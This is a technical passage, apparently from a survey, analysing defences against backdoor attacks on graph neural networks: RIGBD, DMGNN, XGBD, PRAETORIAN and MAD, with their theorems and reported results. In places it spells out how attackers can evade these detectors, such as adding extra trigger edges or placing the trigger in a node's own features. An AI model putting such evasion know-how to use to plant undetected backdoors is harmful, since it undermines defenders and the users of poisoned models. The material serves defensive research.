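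Zhang and colleagues tested this on OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers, which OD mostly misses. They trained a two-layer GCN on the poisoned graph and then removed each node's neighbours one at a time. Cutting a trigger edge changed the prediction far more than cutting a clean edge did.

A defender could use this procedure as a detector, but it is slow. For a model with $L$ layers, on a graph with $N$ nodes, $d$ neighbours per node on average and $M$ features, Zhang and colleagues give the running time as $O(LNd^LM(d+M))$. The factor $d^L$ makes it slow, because every edge of a node needs its own test and every test recomputes the node's surroundings. With two layers, $d^2$ is about 16 on Cora and nearly 200 on OGB-arxiv. An earlier version of the paper, *Robustness-Inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), reports 42.56 seconds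 for the one-at-a-time search and 0.09 seconds for random dropping.

The search also fails when two edges connect the trigger to its victim. On OGB-arxiv, cutting one of the two usually changed the prediction about as little as cutting a clean edge. Likewise, in the example, the victim's score is +1.0 with two trigger nodes attached, and removing one lowers it only to +0.2, which is still class B. An attacker can therefore defeat the search by adding one extra edge per victim, and the version of DPGBA that Yang and colleagues ran on OGB-arxiv already uses two edges per victim.

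### Removing many edges at once

RIGBD replaces the separate tests with a few random ones that cover the whole graph. The defender first trains the backdoored model $f_b$ on the poisoned graph and records its prediction $p_i$ for every labelled node $v_i$. The defender then makes $K$ damaged copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability $\beta$ independently in each copy, and runs the same trained model on all of them. If $p_i^k$ is the prediction for node $v_i$ on copy $k$, the node's score is

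$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_i^k).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when $q$ gives a low probability to a class that is likely under $p$. Suppose the model gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If edge dropping changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01. If it reverses them, the divergence is about 1.76. Zhang and colleagues call the score "prediction variance", although it compares each new prediction with the original one, whereas a statistical variance would use the average of all the predictions.

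One pass of the model scores every labelled node, so the running time grows only linearly with the average number of neighbours. Random dropping can also remove two or three trigger edges in the same round, which the one-at-a-time search never does.

The method scores labelled nodes because a victim needs a label to influence training. It therefore outputs a list of suspected victims and the class they share. It does not identify the trigger nodes, which normally have no labels.

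### Leaving out the node's own features

An ordinary GCN layer averages a node with its neighbours. For detection, RIGBD uses a layer without the node itself,

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big),$$

which has $A$ where the GCN has $A+I$.

If a layer includes a node's own features in its average, dropping edges gives those features more weight, which could give a clean node a high score. In a plain average over a node and four neighbours, the node's own features make up a fifth. If random dropping removes two neighbours, the node's own features make up a third. For a computer vision paper that cites mostly database papers, that shift alone could change the prediction. When the layer uses only the neighbours, each is equally likely to be dropped, so the expected mix stays the same.

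Zhang and colleagues argue that leaving out a node's own features has little effect on predictions for victims. Triggers have to work on many different nodes, so a trigger that is still attached after edges are dropped should control the prediction with or without the victim's own features. Those features matter for accuracy, but the defender uses this layer only to find suspects and can train any GNN as the final classifier.

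Under this formula, a model with two such layers bases its prediction for the victim only on the features of nodes that can be reached from the victim in exactly two steps. These include the victim's own features, through a step to a neighbour and back. A trigger node attached directly to the victim is one step away, so its features reach the prediction only if there is also a two-step route, for example through a second trigger node linked to both. In the usual trigger of three linked nodes with one edge to the victim, the other two nodes are two steps away, so their features can reach the prediction. The features of a single trigger node attached by a single edge would not. A defender worried about single-node triggers could use a model with one or three layers, which avoids this problem.

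### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues support the method with theorems. They assume that a node's features come from a distribution that depends on its class, are independent of one another, and do not exceed some limit $B$ in absolute value.

Theorem 1 states that random dropping does not change a single layer's expected output for a clean node, $\mathbb E[h_i^k]=\mathbb E[h_i]$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Here $h_i$ is the output before the non-linear function. The result follows from the symmetry between neighbours and does not require them to share the node's class.

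However, an unchanged average does not guarantee a low score. Suppose a clean node has one neighbour at −1 and another at +1, so their average is 0. If one neighbour is dropped, the output becomes −1 or +1, and these also average to 0. But the prediction may change in both cases, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the changes add up in the score instead of cancelling out.

Theorem 2 deals with the size of these swings. Let $\deg(i)_k$ be the number of neighbours that node $i$ still has in round $k$, and $\rho(W)$ the largest singular value of the weight matrix, meaning the most that it can stretch any vector. Then

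$$P\big(\|h_i^k-\mathbb E[h_i]\|_2\ge t\big)\le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{\deg(i)_k\,t^2}{2\rho^2(W)B^2M}\right).$$

This bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the $M$ features and adding up the probabilities. The inequality limits how likely the average of bounded random values is to stray far from its expectation. The more neighbours a node keeps, the less its output is likely to stray.

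The bound is a very weak guarantee. OGB-arxiv has 128 features, and a typical node would keep about seven of its fourteen neighbours at $\beta=0.5$. If we set $B$ and $\rho$ to 1, the right-hand side drops below 100% only for distances above 14, although no output in this example can be longer than about 11.3. A node would have to keep roughly 2,200 neighbours to guarantee a distance below 1 with 95% probability. Real features vary much less than $B$ allows, so real outputs should be much more stable than the bound suggests. The theorem is better evidence that outputs become more stable with more neighbours than that they are stable enough on any particular graph.

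Both theorems cover only clean nodes and a single layer. Theorem 3 covers victim nodes, but it concerns how often random dropping removes their trigger edges. The evidence that a victim's prediction changes sharply once the trigger is gone is empirical, from tests like the one on OGB-arxiv. The finding is plausible, since a backdoored model that still predicted the target class without the trigger would be misclassifying ordinary nodes. But if a victim already resembles the target class, its prediction might change very little.

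### How many rounds a victim needs

If a single edge connects the trigger to its victim, random dropping removes that edge in $K\beta$ rounds on average. With $\beta=0.5$ and $K=20$, that is 10 rounds, and the chance that the edge is never dropped is about one in a million.

With $\beta=0.1$ and $K=2$, the chance of removing the edge at least once is only $1-0.9^2=19\%$. Zhang and colleagues measured a recall of 17.4% with these settings. The two numbers are close, which suggests that the detector finds most of the victims that lose their trigger and hardly any of the others. If so, the low recall comes from too few removals, which the defender can fix with little extra computation. Raising $K$ to 20 while keeping $\beta=0.1$ would increase the chance of a removal to 88%.

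If $m$ edges connect the trigger to the victim and all of them must be dropped, the chance of dropping them all in a given round is $\beta^m$. The table gives the results for $\beta=0.5$ and $K=20$.

| Edges between trigger and victim | Chance of losing all of them in one round | Expected number of such rounds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 25% | 5 | 99.7% |
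| 3 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 93.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.6 | 47.0% |

Random dropping therefore still works against triggers with two or three edges, though fewer rounds are informative. The choice of $\beta$ matters much more than with a single edge. At $\beta=0.1$, a three-edge trigger would lose all its edges in one round out of a thousand, so 20 rounds would give a 2% chance of this happening at least once. An attacker could respond with five or more edges, which would require a larger trigger or more links from the same few nodes, and the defender could then raise $K$. These calculations somewhat understate the defender's chances, because losing two of three edges can already weaken a trigger enough to change the prediction.

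A very high $\beta$ would make clean nodes' predictions unstable too, because they would lose most of their neighbours in every round. In many rounds a node would lose all its neighbours, and RIGBD would then restore its original edges. A victim whose only neighbour is a trigger node can therefore never be separated from it, because RIGBD restores that edge whenever it is dropped. If the victim also has one ordinary neighbour, the useful rounds are those that drop the trigger edge and keep the other one. At $\beta=0.5$ this happens a quarter of the time, which is still enough over 20 rounds.

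### Choosing the target class and the cutoff

The defender ranks the nodes by score and has to decide where to cut the ranking. CoGBD flags a fixed 3% of the nodes, while RIGBD uses the labels to set the cutoff. In a dirty-label attack, all victims carry the same label, so if they have the highest scores, the ranking should begin with a long run of that label. RIGBD takes the label of the top-ranked node as the target class and places the cutoff where the run ends.

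Here is an invented ranking from a graph with three classes and six victims, all of them labelled B.

| Rank | Score | Label | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | B | victim |
| 2 | 19.4 | B | victim |
| 3 | 18.8 | B | victim |
| 4 | 17.2 | B | clean |
| 5 | 15.9 | B | victim |
| 6 | 14.1 | B | victim |
| 7 | 5.2 | A | clean |
| 8 | 4.9 | C | clean |
| 9 | 4.6 | A | clean |
| 10 | 4.3 | B | victim |

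The rule identifies B as the target class and flags the first six nodes. Five of them are victims, so precision is 83%. The sixth victim is too far down the list to be flagged, so recall is also 83%. The defender needed no clean data and no estimate of how many nodes the attacker had poisoned.

Now suppose that one more clean node, labelled A, has a score of 22.7. It ranks first, so the rule selects A as the target class. The run ends at the next node, which is labelled B, so the defender flags one clean node and misses all six victims, even though the ranking of the victims is as good as before.

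The chance that a clean node outranks every victim depends on the most extreme clean node, not the average one. If a tenth of the training nodes have labels, as in the experiments of Ding and colleagues, OGB-arxiv has about 13,500 labelled nodes, and a single extreme clean node among them is enough. The KL divergence also has no upper limit. If the model is 99% sure of a class and one damaged copy reduces that to one in a million, this round alone adds about 13.7 to the score. Having many victims makes this outcome somewhat less likely, because the clean node has to beat the highest-scoring victim.

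The rule also selects a target class when there has been no attack, because some node always ranks first. The damage is probably small. If labels at the top of a clean ranking were random and the classes equally common, a run of same-class nodes would average 1.5 nodes with three classes and about 1.2 with seven. RIGBD's training step, which lowers the model's confidence in the supposed target class on the flagged nodes, would then act on only a node or two. When Ding and colleagues applied RIGBD to three clean graphs, accuracy fell only from 83.49% to 83.41% on Cora, from 84.93% to 84.86% on PubMed and from 65.60% to 65.53% on OGB-arxiv. Prune lowered accuracy by about two points on Cora and OGB-arxiv in the same tests.

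The length of the run could serve as a rough test for an attack. Under the same assumption of random labels, a run of at least five would occur by chance on about 1.2% of clean graphs with three classes, and on far fewer with seven. Yang and colleagues use a similar safeguard in their detector, which skips the training step against a target class unless at least five suspects share a label. Their detector can also keep several groups of suspects with different labels, while RIGBD's rule allows for only one target class and would leave a second backdoor in place. However, if the attacker has poisoned only ten nodes, as in many tests on the small Cora graph, a detector that requires at least five suspects but finds only four would take no action.

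### Clean nodes with few or dissimilar neighbours

Nodes with few neighbours are the most likely source of false alarms. Consider a clean node with four neighbours, three from its own class and one from another. At $\beta=0.5$, the odd neighbour has a one in 16 chance of being the only one left in any given round, and the prediction then depends entirely on a node of the wrong class. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds is 72%. If the node had fourteen neighbours, the chance per round would be one in 16,384.

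The detector can still easily distinguish a victim with one trigger edge from the clean node, since the victim loses its trigger in about 10 rounds and the clean node has about 1.25 bad rounds. But a victim with three trigger edges loses all of them in only 2.5 rounds on average, and some such victims will have fewer of these rounds than some clean nodes have bad rounds. The detector is therefore weakest when the attacker uses several edges on a sparse graph such as Cora, where nodes typically have four neighbours.

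Low homophily makes this worse. If a clean node has two neighbours from different classes, it keeps just one of them in half of all rounds, and its prediction may follow whichever remains. On a graph with many such nodes, one of them could easily reach the top of the ranking. Theorem 1 still holds there, but it doesn't help because it covers only the average, and the detector adds up the swings.

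There is also an opposite effect. Where neighbours are a poor guide to a node's class, a model that relies on them alone should make less confident predictions for clean nodes, which leaves those predictions less room to change. A trigger is still a reliable guide to the target class, so the victims' predictions should stay confident until the trigger disappears. Which effect is stronger will depend on the graph.

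Flickr, where linked nodes often differ in class, offers some evidence of how RIGBD performs on such graphs. In the tests in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, RIGBD cut the attack success rate on Flickr to zero for GTA and UGBA and to 9.81% for DPGBA. These figures include the effect of RIGBD's training step, so they don't measure detection on its own. But Flickr nodes have about ten or more links each, which gives them some of the stability that Theorem 2 describes. The result is therefore little evidence of how RIGBD performs on graphs where neighbours are both few and dissimilar.

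### No trigger edge to drop

SPEAR changes a few of the victim's own features and adds no edges, so there are no trigger edges for RIGBD to drop. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* repeats the edge-dropping experiment under this attack, removing the edges around each node in turn, and finds that the changes in the victims' predictions are indistinguishable from those of clean nodes.

Leaving out the node's own features makes the detector even less suited to this attack. The trigger is in the features that the special layer ignores, so in a two-layer model it can affect the victim's prediction only by passing to a neighbour and back. But restoring the node's own features would not solve the problem. Suppose a victim with the features (−1, 1) has four neighbours with (−1, 0). Its score in the earlier example is $-1+6/5=+0.2$, which is class B. Dropping the edges to two neighbours makes the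 trigger a larger share of the average and raises the score to $-1+6/3=+1.0$. Dropping edges therefore strengthens the backdoor's effect on this node, and the prediction becomes more confident and never flips.

Two groups of researchers have measured the result. The table compares SPEAR's ASR with and without RIGBD.

| Graph | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, no defence | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, RIGBD | Ding and colleagues, no defence | Ding and colleagues, RIGBD |
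|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.27% | 62.28% | 98.85% | 91.56% |
| PubMed | 92.84% | 89.95% | 95.03% | 95.33% |
| Flickr | 100.00% | 99.99% | not tested | not tested |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.56% | 96.61% | 96.95% | 96.20% |

RIGBD has practically no effect except on Cora, where the two measurements of the attack success rate (ASR) are almost 30 points apart and even the lower one is 62%. Against subgraph triggers, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* found that RIGBD kept the ASR below 15% on all four graphs, although some other papers report much higher rates for particular attacks.

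The same weakness should affect any detector that disturbs the graph's edges and watches the predictions. *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more broadly that detectors based on unstable predictions struggle with feature attacks in general. It instead tracks the loss on each node during training, which does not depend on where the attacker put the trigger.

A defender who runs RIGBD on a graph poisoned by SPEAR would have little reason to suspect that it had failed. The rule for the target class still selects a class and flags some nodes, and clean accuracy looks normal. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports clean accuracy with RIGBD of 83.88% on Cora and 66.63% on OGB-arxiv, within 0.3 percentage points of the undefended model. The only visible warning might be a short run of matching labels at the top of the ranking, but the same run would appear on a clean graph.

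## Finding the trigger nodes as well, by masking and combined scores

RIGBD finds victims but leaves the attached trigger nodes in the graph. A defender who also finds the trigger nodes can delete them and has more examples of the trigger to train against. Several methods therefore look for the part of the graph that produces a suspicious prediction.

### Explanations that point to a trigger

An explanation method for a GNN finds a small part of the graph that accounts for most of a prediction. If a backdoored model relies almost entirely on the trigger, that part should be the trigger. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022) applies this idea to models that classify whole graphs. It uses measures of explanation quality to identify suspicious graphs, then takes the most important subgraph of each as the probable trigger.

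In *XGBD*, Guan, Du and Liu (2023) also work with whole graphs. They train a model on the poisoned data and extract an explanation of at most four or six nodes from each training graph. They then add the direct neighbours of those nodes and run the model on this subgraph alone. A trigger is small and is enough by itself for the model to predict the recorded label, so the loss on a poisoned graph's subgraph is almost zero. The loss is higher for clean graphs because the evidence for an ordinary class is usually spread over the whole graph.

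On three sets of molecules and proteins, XGBD classified 92% to 98% of the graphs correctly as poisoned or clean, compared with 90% for a detector that flagged nothing, since only a tenth of the graphs were poisoned. The chance that it rated a random poisoned graph as more suspicious than a random clean one is more informative, and ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. XGBD is slow. Its default explainer took 23 to 88 seconds per graph, and the fastest alternative took about one second. At one second per node, the roughly 13,500 labelled nodes of OGB-arxiv would take almost four hours.

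Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DMGNN*, apply a related idea to node classification. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the model's prediction. For a victim, removing the trigger is such a change. DMGNN adds random noise to the edges around a node and trains a second network to turn the noisy graph back into a plausible one, $\bar G$. The training loss is

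$$\mathcal L=\lambda\mathcal L_c+\mathcal L_d,\qquad \mathcal L_c=-\mathbb E\,\ln\big(1-f(\bar G)[\hat y]\big),$$

where $f(\bar G)[\hat y]$ is the probability that the classifier still gives to the node's original label. If that probability stays at 0.9, the node adds 2.3 to $\mathcal L_c$, and if it falls to 0.1, the node adds only 0.1. The other term, $\mathcal L_d$, keeps $\bar G$ close to the original graph.

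The defender must also find the target class. Sui and colleagues try each class in turn. They reason that an explanation for the true target class will flip nodes of every other class to it, while explanations for other classes will not do so consistently. DMGNN then generates many candidate subgraphs for each suspected victim and keeps those that give the target class a confidence of at least 0.9. It deletes the one whose removal makes the classifier most confident in some other class.

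DMGNN cut the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to between 0.5% and 2.5% on the four standard graphs, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. Without the counterfactual term, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was 71.8%. However, Sui and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training data, about 65 nodes on Cora instead of the usual 10. They also give no precision or recall, so their results don't show how often the deleted piece was really the trigger. The noise affects only edges, so DMGNN has no obvious way to find a feature trigger such as SPEAR's.

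### Masking a node and watching its neighbours

To move a victim into the target class, a trigger must outweigh the evidence from the victim's own features and its ordinary neighbours. PRAETORIAN, the defence proposed by Yang and colleagues, is based on this requirement. The attacker can meet it with a few trigger nodes that each have a strong effect, or with a group of nodes whose combined effect is strong, and PRAETORIAN has one score for each case.

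The external-influence score covers strong individual nodes. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, then hides the features of one node at a time and runs the classifier again. Let $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ be the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after the defender hides node $i$. The change in that neighbour's prediction is

$$d_j=\mathrm{KL}(p_j,\bar p_j)+\mathrm{JS}(p_j,\bar p_j),$$

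and the score $S_{\text{ext}}(i)$ is the average of $d_j$ over all neighbours of node $i$.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. PRAETORIAN can find trigger nodes directly because it gives a high score to the node that causes a prediction to change, whereas RIGBD gives a high score to the node whose prediction changes.

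In the two-feature example from the first section, the victim has a score of +0.2 (class B) because of one trigger node with the values (−1, 1). If the defender replaces the trigger node's features with zeros, the score drops to −0.8 and the victim returns to class A. Zeroing the features of the ordinary neighbour with the value −1.2 instead raises the score to +0.44, and the victim stays in class B.

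With two such trigger nodes, the victim's score is +1.0, and hiding one of them lowers it only to about +0.17. The victim stays in class B, so neither trigger node looks especially influential. The search that cuts one edge at a time fails for the same reason.

### Predicting a hidden node from its surroundings

The internal-correlation score is meant for triggers whose nodes act together. It uses a masked autoencoder like the one in *GraphMAE* (2022), which hides the features of some nodes and learns to predict them from the rest of the graph. GraphMAE also masks the encoded vector of each hidden node before decoding, which encourages the network to rely on that node's neighbours.

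In PRAETORIAN, the autoencoder is a two-layer graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The defender hides a tenth of the nodes at a time during training. Afterwards, the defender hides each candidate node $i$ and compares its true features $x_i$ with the prediction $x_i'$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}(i)=\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^{\gamma},\qquad S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\mathcal L_{\text{int}}(i)}.$$

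A node that the network predicts well gets a high score. Yang and colleagues argue that trigger patterns must be easy for a model to memorise, so the network should be able to predict the hidden part of a trigger from the visible part. Ordinary neighbourhoods are less regular, so their hidden parts should be harder to predict.

The exponent $\gamma$, normally 3, exaggerates the differences between scores. With $\gamma=3$, a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1,000 and one of 0.5 gives 8, whereas with $\gamma=1$ the scores would be 10 and 2. On Cora, averaged over four attacks, trigger recall was 35% with $\gamma=1$, 92.43% for every tested value from 3 to 9, and 45% with $\gamma=15$. At $\gamma=15$, some losses become too small for the computer to handle reliably.

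### Combining the scores and selecting nodes

The defender first runs the whole selection procedure on each score separately. The weight $w$ of a score is the number of suspected victims it yields multiplied by the number of suspected trigger nodes, and the combined score is

$$S=w_{\text{int}}\,S_{\text{int}}+w_{\text{ext}}\,S_{\text{ext}}.$$

A score that flags no nodes gets zero weight. But the weights count every flagged node, whether or not it is poisoned, so a score that raises many false alarms also gains weight. On PubMed, this weighting still worked better than equal weights in three of four attacks. Equal weights lowered victim recall from 100% to 50.5% for DPGBA, from 91.5% to 31% for SBA and from 75.55% to 61.5% for GTA, but raised it from 94.5% to 98% for UGBA. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because Yang and colleagues don't put the two scores on a common scale.

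Most high scores are on trigger nodes, but the labels that reveal the target class are on victims. PRAETORIAN therefore raises each combined score to at least the third power and spreads it along the edges for as many steps as the model has layers. It skips edges between labelled nodes so that a victim does not pass its score to labelled clean neighbours.

The defender then ranks the labelled nodes and looks for the largest gap between consecutive scores within the top 10%. The nodes above the gap are the initial suspects. PRAETORIAN groups them by label and discards any group with fewer than five nodes. If no group remains, it takes no further action.

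If exactly one group remains, the defender presumes that its label is the target class. The defender then goes through the ranking again from the top and collects every node with that label, stopping after three consecutive nodes with other labels. This can extend the list well beyond the gap. With 160 victims on Cora, a tenth of the labelled nodes would probably be fewer than 50, yet PRAETORIAN found 99% of the victims. If several groups remain, the attacker may have several target classes, so the defender keeps each group without extending it.

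In the invented ranking from the section on RIGBD, a clean node labelled A with a score of 22.7 made RIGBD choose the wrong target class. PRAETORIAN's rule would handle the same ranking correctly, provided the top 10% included the first eight nodes. The largest gap is between 14.1 and 5.2, with one node labelled A and six labelled B above it. The scan discards the single A for lack of support and collects the six nodes labelled B, five of which are victims.

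To find the trigger nodes, the defender searches the neighbourhood of each group of victims in the original graph, again to the depth of the model. The defender counts a node there as a trigger node if it is not a suspected victim and its spread score is at least that of the group's lowest-scoring victim. The defender does not need to know how large the triggers are.

The gap matters because the number of poisoned nodes is unknown. Yang and colleagues also tried flagging a fixed share of nodes on PubMed as trigger nodes and treating their neighbours as victims. Flagging the top 1% gave a recall of 97.25% for victims but a precision of only 19.43%, and flagging the top 3% reduced precision to 5.53%. In the same comparison, the gap rule had a precision of 95.39% and a recall of 91.63%.

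### What the decomposition theorem proves

Yang and colleagues support the use of two scores with a theorem. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the victim's class scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, when the attacker adds only the part $S$ of the trigger. They split this change with Harsanyi dividends, a tool from game theory that gives each combination of parts only the effect that its smaller combinations don't already explain:

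$$\Phi_S=\Delta(S)-\sum_{R\subsetneq S}\Phi_R .$$

The external influence $EI$ of a trigger $T$ is the sum of the dividends of its single parts, and the internal correlation $IC$ is the sum of all the other dividends. The full effect is the sum of the two, $\Delta(T)=EI+IC$.

In the two-feature example, the victim's score is −1.0 without a trigger, +0.2 with one trigger node and +1.0 with two. Each trigger node has a dividend of 1.2, so $EI=2.4$. The full change is 2.0, which gives $IC=-0.4$. $IC$ is negative because the second node adds less than the first. If the score instead stayed the same with either node alone but rose by 2.0 with both, then $EI=0$ and $IC=2.0$. Yang and colleagues show that a two-layer GNN can behave like this.

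By the theorem, if the full effect has size at least $\Theta$, then $EI$ or $IC$ must have size at least $\Theta/2$. This follows from the triangle inequality, since two vectors shorter than $\Theta/2$ cannot add up to one of length $\Theta$. The same result would hold for any way of splitting the effect in two. It also does not cover clean nodes, which influence their neighbours too.

PRAETORIAN does not compute $EI$ or $IC$ either, because the defender would have to know the victim and the trigger, and searching for them among $d$ candidate nodes would mean checking up to $2^d-1$ combinations. It uses two practical scores as substitutes, of which the internal score, $S_{\text{int}}$, is the less close match. $IC$ measures a joint effect on the victim's prediction, while $S_{\text{int}}$ measures how well a node's features can be predicted from its surroundings, and a group of nodes can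 have either property without the other.

Yang and colleagues give conditions under which the scores do reflect the exact quantities. For the external score, the trigger nodes must act independently, hiding a node must have the same effect as removing it, and the victim must be among its neighbours. If a trigger has $m$ nodes with at most $D$ neighbours each, there are $C$ classes and $EI$ has at least size $E$ when measured in probabilities, then some trigger node has a score of at least

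$$\frac{E^2}{C\,D\,m^2}.$$

This guarantee applies to a version of the score that also divides by the number of classes. With seven classes, three trigger nodes, three neighbours each and the largest possible $E$ ($\sqrt2$), it is only about 0.011. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing trigger nodes from clean ones would also require a limit on the clean nodes' scores. For the internal score, one condition is that the autoencoder can accurately predict the hidden trigger node, which is most of what one would want to prove.

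### How closely the practical scores follow the exact ones

The triggers are known in experiments, unlike in real use, so Yang and colleagues calculated the exact effects for 1,000 victims with three-node triggers on Cora and PubMed by running the model on all eight combinations of trigger nodes for each victim. They did the same for clean subgraphs of equal size and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

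The correlation between a node's external score and its exact individual effect averaged 0.66, and the correlation between a trigger's average internal score and its exact joint effect averaged 0.61. Both were positive in all 40 runs. But each ranking includes both trigger nodes and clean nodes. If trigger nodes are high on both measures and clean nodes are low on both, the correlation will be high even if the score ranks trigger nodes poorly among themselves.

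A high correlation also does not guarantee detection. On PubMed, the external score had a correlation of 0.85 for DPGBA, but that score alone found only 2% of the victims. The internal score had a correlation of 0.86 for UGBA, but alone it found 19%. The selection rule works only if poisoned nodes stand out at the very top of the ranking, which a correlation over the whole ranking barely measures.

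### Detection results

Across SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four standard graphs, PRAETORIAN averaged 98.52% precision and 94.58% recall for victims, and 98.64% precision and 91.20% recall for trigger nodes. The table shows victim recall on two of the graphs for each score alone and for the combination.

| Graph | Attack | Internal score only | External score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
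| PubMed | SBA | 80.00% | 14.50% | 91.50% |
| PubMed | GTA | 15.50% | 73.00% | 75.55% |
| PubMed | UGBA | 19.00% | 92.00% | 94.50% |
| PubMed | DPGBA | 100.00% | 2.00% | 100.00% |
| OGB-arxiv | SBA | 99.91% | 0.00% | 99.91% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 0.00% | 88.67% | 88.85% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 90.97% | 0.00% | 90.97% |
| OGB-arxiv | DPGBA | 86.55% | 0.00% | 86.55% |

There is a strong case for using both scores, since each misses every victim of at least one attack on OGB-arxiv. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the triggers. DPGBA builds tightly linked groups of trigger nodes, so when the defender hides one, the others keep the backdoor active. GTA and UGBA often connect only one trigger node to the victim, so there is no other trigger node to predict it from.

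This explanation fits most of the table but not UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where the internal score found 91% of the victims and the external score found none. Perhaps the autoencoder can learn features that recur across 565 triggers even if each trigger has only one connected node. A defender who knows only which attack was used cannot tell which score will work.

Recall for trigger nodes was lowest on PubMed, at 70.33% for SBA and 75.55% for GTA. Besides the single connections, one reason Yang and colleagues give is that some victims already belonged to the target class, so hiding the trigger barely changed their predictions. The results also depend on the network inside the detector. On Cora, replacing the GAT with a graph isomorphism network (GIN) lowered victim precision for DPGBA from 91.21% to 68.61%, and replacing it with a GCN lowered victim recall for SBA from 100% to 52%.

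Yang and colleagues did not test PRAETORIAN against SPEAR, and there is reason to expect it to miss the attack. SPEAR's trigger is in the victim's own features, but the external score measures only what happens to a node's neighbours. The internal score is computed by hiding the altered features and predicting them from clean neighbours. This should be difficult, and a poor prediction gives a low score. The theorem covers feature triggers, but that doesn't help if neither practical score responds to them.

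On OGB-arxiv, calculating the scores took 1,560 seconds, selecting the nodes 40 seconds and training the final classifier 16 seconds, with a peak of 10.7 GB of graphics memory. A faster version cut detection time to 5% of the original, or about 80 seconds, by recalculating only the surroundings of each hidden node and skipping nodes too far from any labelled one. The original times are hard to interpret because scoring OGB-arxiv took only 2.2 times as long as scoring PubMed (700 seconds), although OGB-arxiv has 8.6 times as many nodes. If the defender ran the model once per node on both graphs, the difference should have been much larger, so the two runs probably differed in how many nodes they scored or how they grouped the calculations.

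### When high and low reconstruction errors are both suspicious

OD and CoGBD flag nodes with a high reconstruction error, while a low error is suspicious under PRAETORIAN's internal score. These opposite criteria are compatible because the networks work from different inputs.

| Detector | Node's own features | What the network predicts | Suspicious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OD | visible | the node's features and edges | high |
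| CoGBD | visible | the node's features and its neighbours' combined features | high |
| PRAETORIAN | hidden | the node's features | low |

OD's network reconstructs a node from input that includes the node itself, and its error is high mainly when the node is unlike most others. PRAETORIAN's network has to reconstruct a masked node from its context, so its error is low if the context reveals the node's features. Three linked trigger nodes with the same very unusual features would therefore have a high OD error, because such nodes are rare in the graph as a whole, but a low masked error, because the other two reveal the features of the masked one.

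In Yang and colleagues' experiments on OGB-arxiv, the attacks differed in which of the two signs they showed. UGBA showed both, since OD cut its ASR to 1.72% and the internal score found most of its victims. OD stopped GTA completely, while the internal score found nothing. The internal score worked against DPGBA, but OD left an ASR of 93.97%. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, which introduced both OD and DPGBA, had already shown that the errors of DPGBA's trigger nodes in OD's autoencoder are close to the average for clean nodes.

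CoGBD is harder to reconcile with PRAETORIAN because both compare a node with its neighbours. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* found that DPGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv hardly resemble their neighbours, yet PRAETORIAN's internal score finds most of the attack's victims on that graph. These findings can both be true because a node's features can be predictable from its neighbours' features without resembling them. Suppose every trigger consists of three linked nodes with the features (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The average of any two nodes' features points in the opposite direction from the third node's features, so feature-based homophily is as low as possible. But multiplying that average by −2 gives the third node's features. A network trained on hundreds of such triggers could learn this rule and use it to predict a hidden node.

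The effect of trigger size also fits this account. When DPGBA's triggers grew from one node to five, CoGBD's recall for trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv fell from 100% to 18%, while PRAETORIAN's on Cora rose from 88% to 100%. More trigger nodes can hide a mismatch with the surroundings, but they also give a masked autoencoder more information to use. The comparison is only suggestive because the two methods were tested on different graphs.

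Reversing OD's ranking would flag the most typical nodes in the graph, so a defender cannot turn OD into PRAETORIAN this way. A trigger can also escape both kinds of test if its nodes have ordinary features and are no easier to predict from their neighbours than clean nodes are.

### Three simpler signals

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, combine three measurements that need no autoencoder. Their method, MAD (Multidimensional Anomaly Detection), looks for:

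- nodes whose feature values have a high standard deviation, since generated features tend to look unnatural;
- edges between nodes whose representations in a trained GCN are far apart;
- nodes with unusually confident predictions, measured by the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$.

A prediction of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 has an entropy of about 0.06, while one of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of about 0.95. For each measurement, MAD flags the most extreme 3% on Cora and PubMed and 1% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It deletes the flagged nodes and edges before the defender trains the final model.

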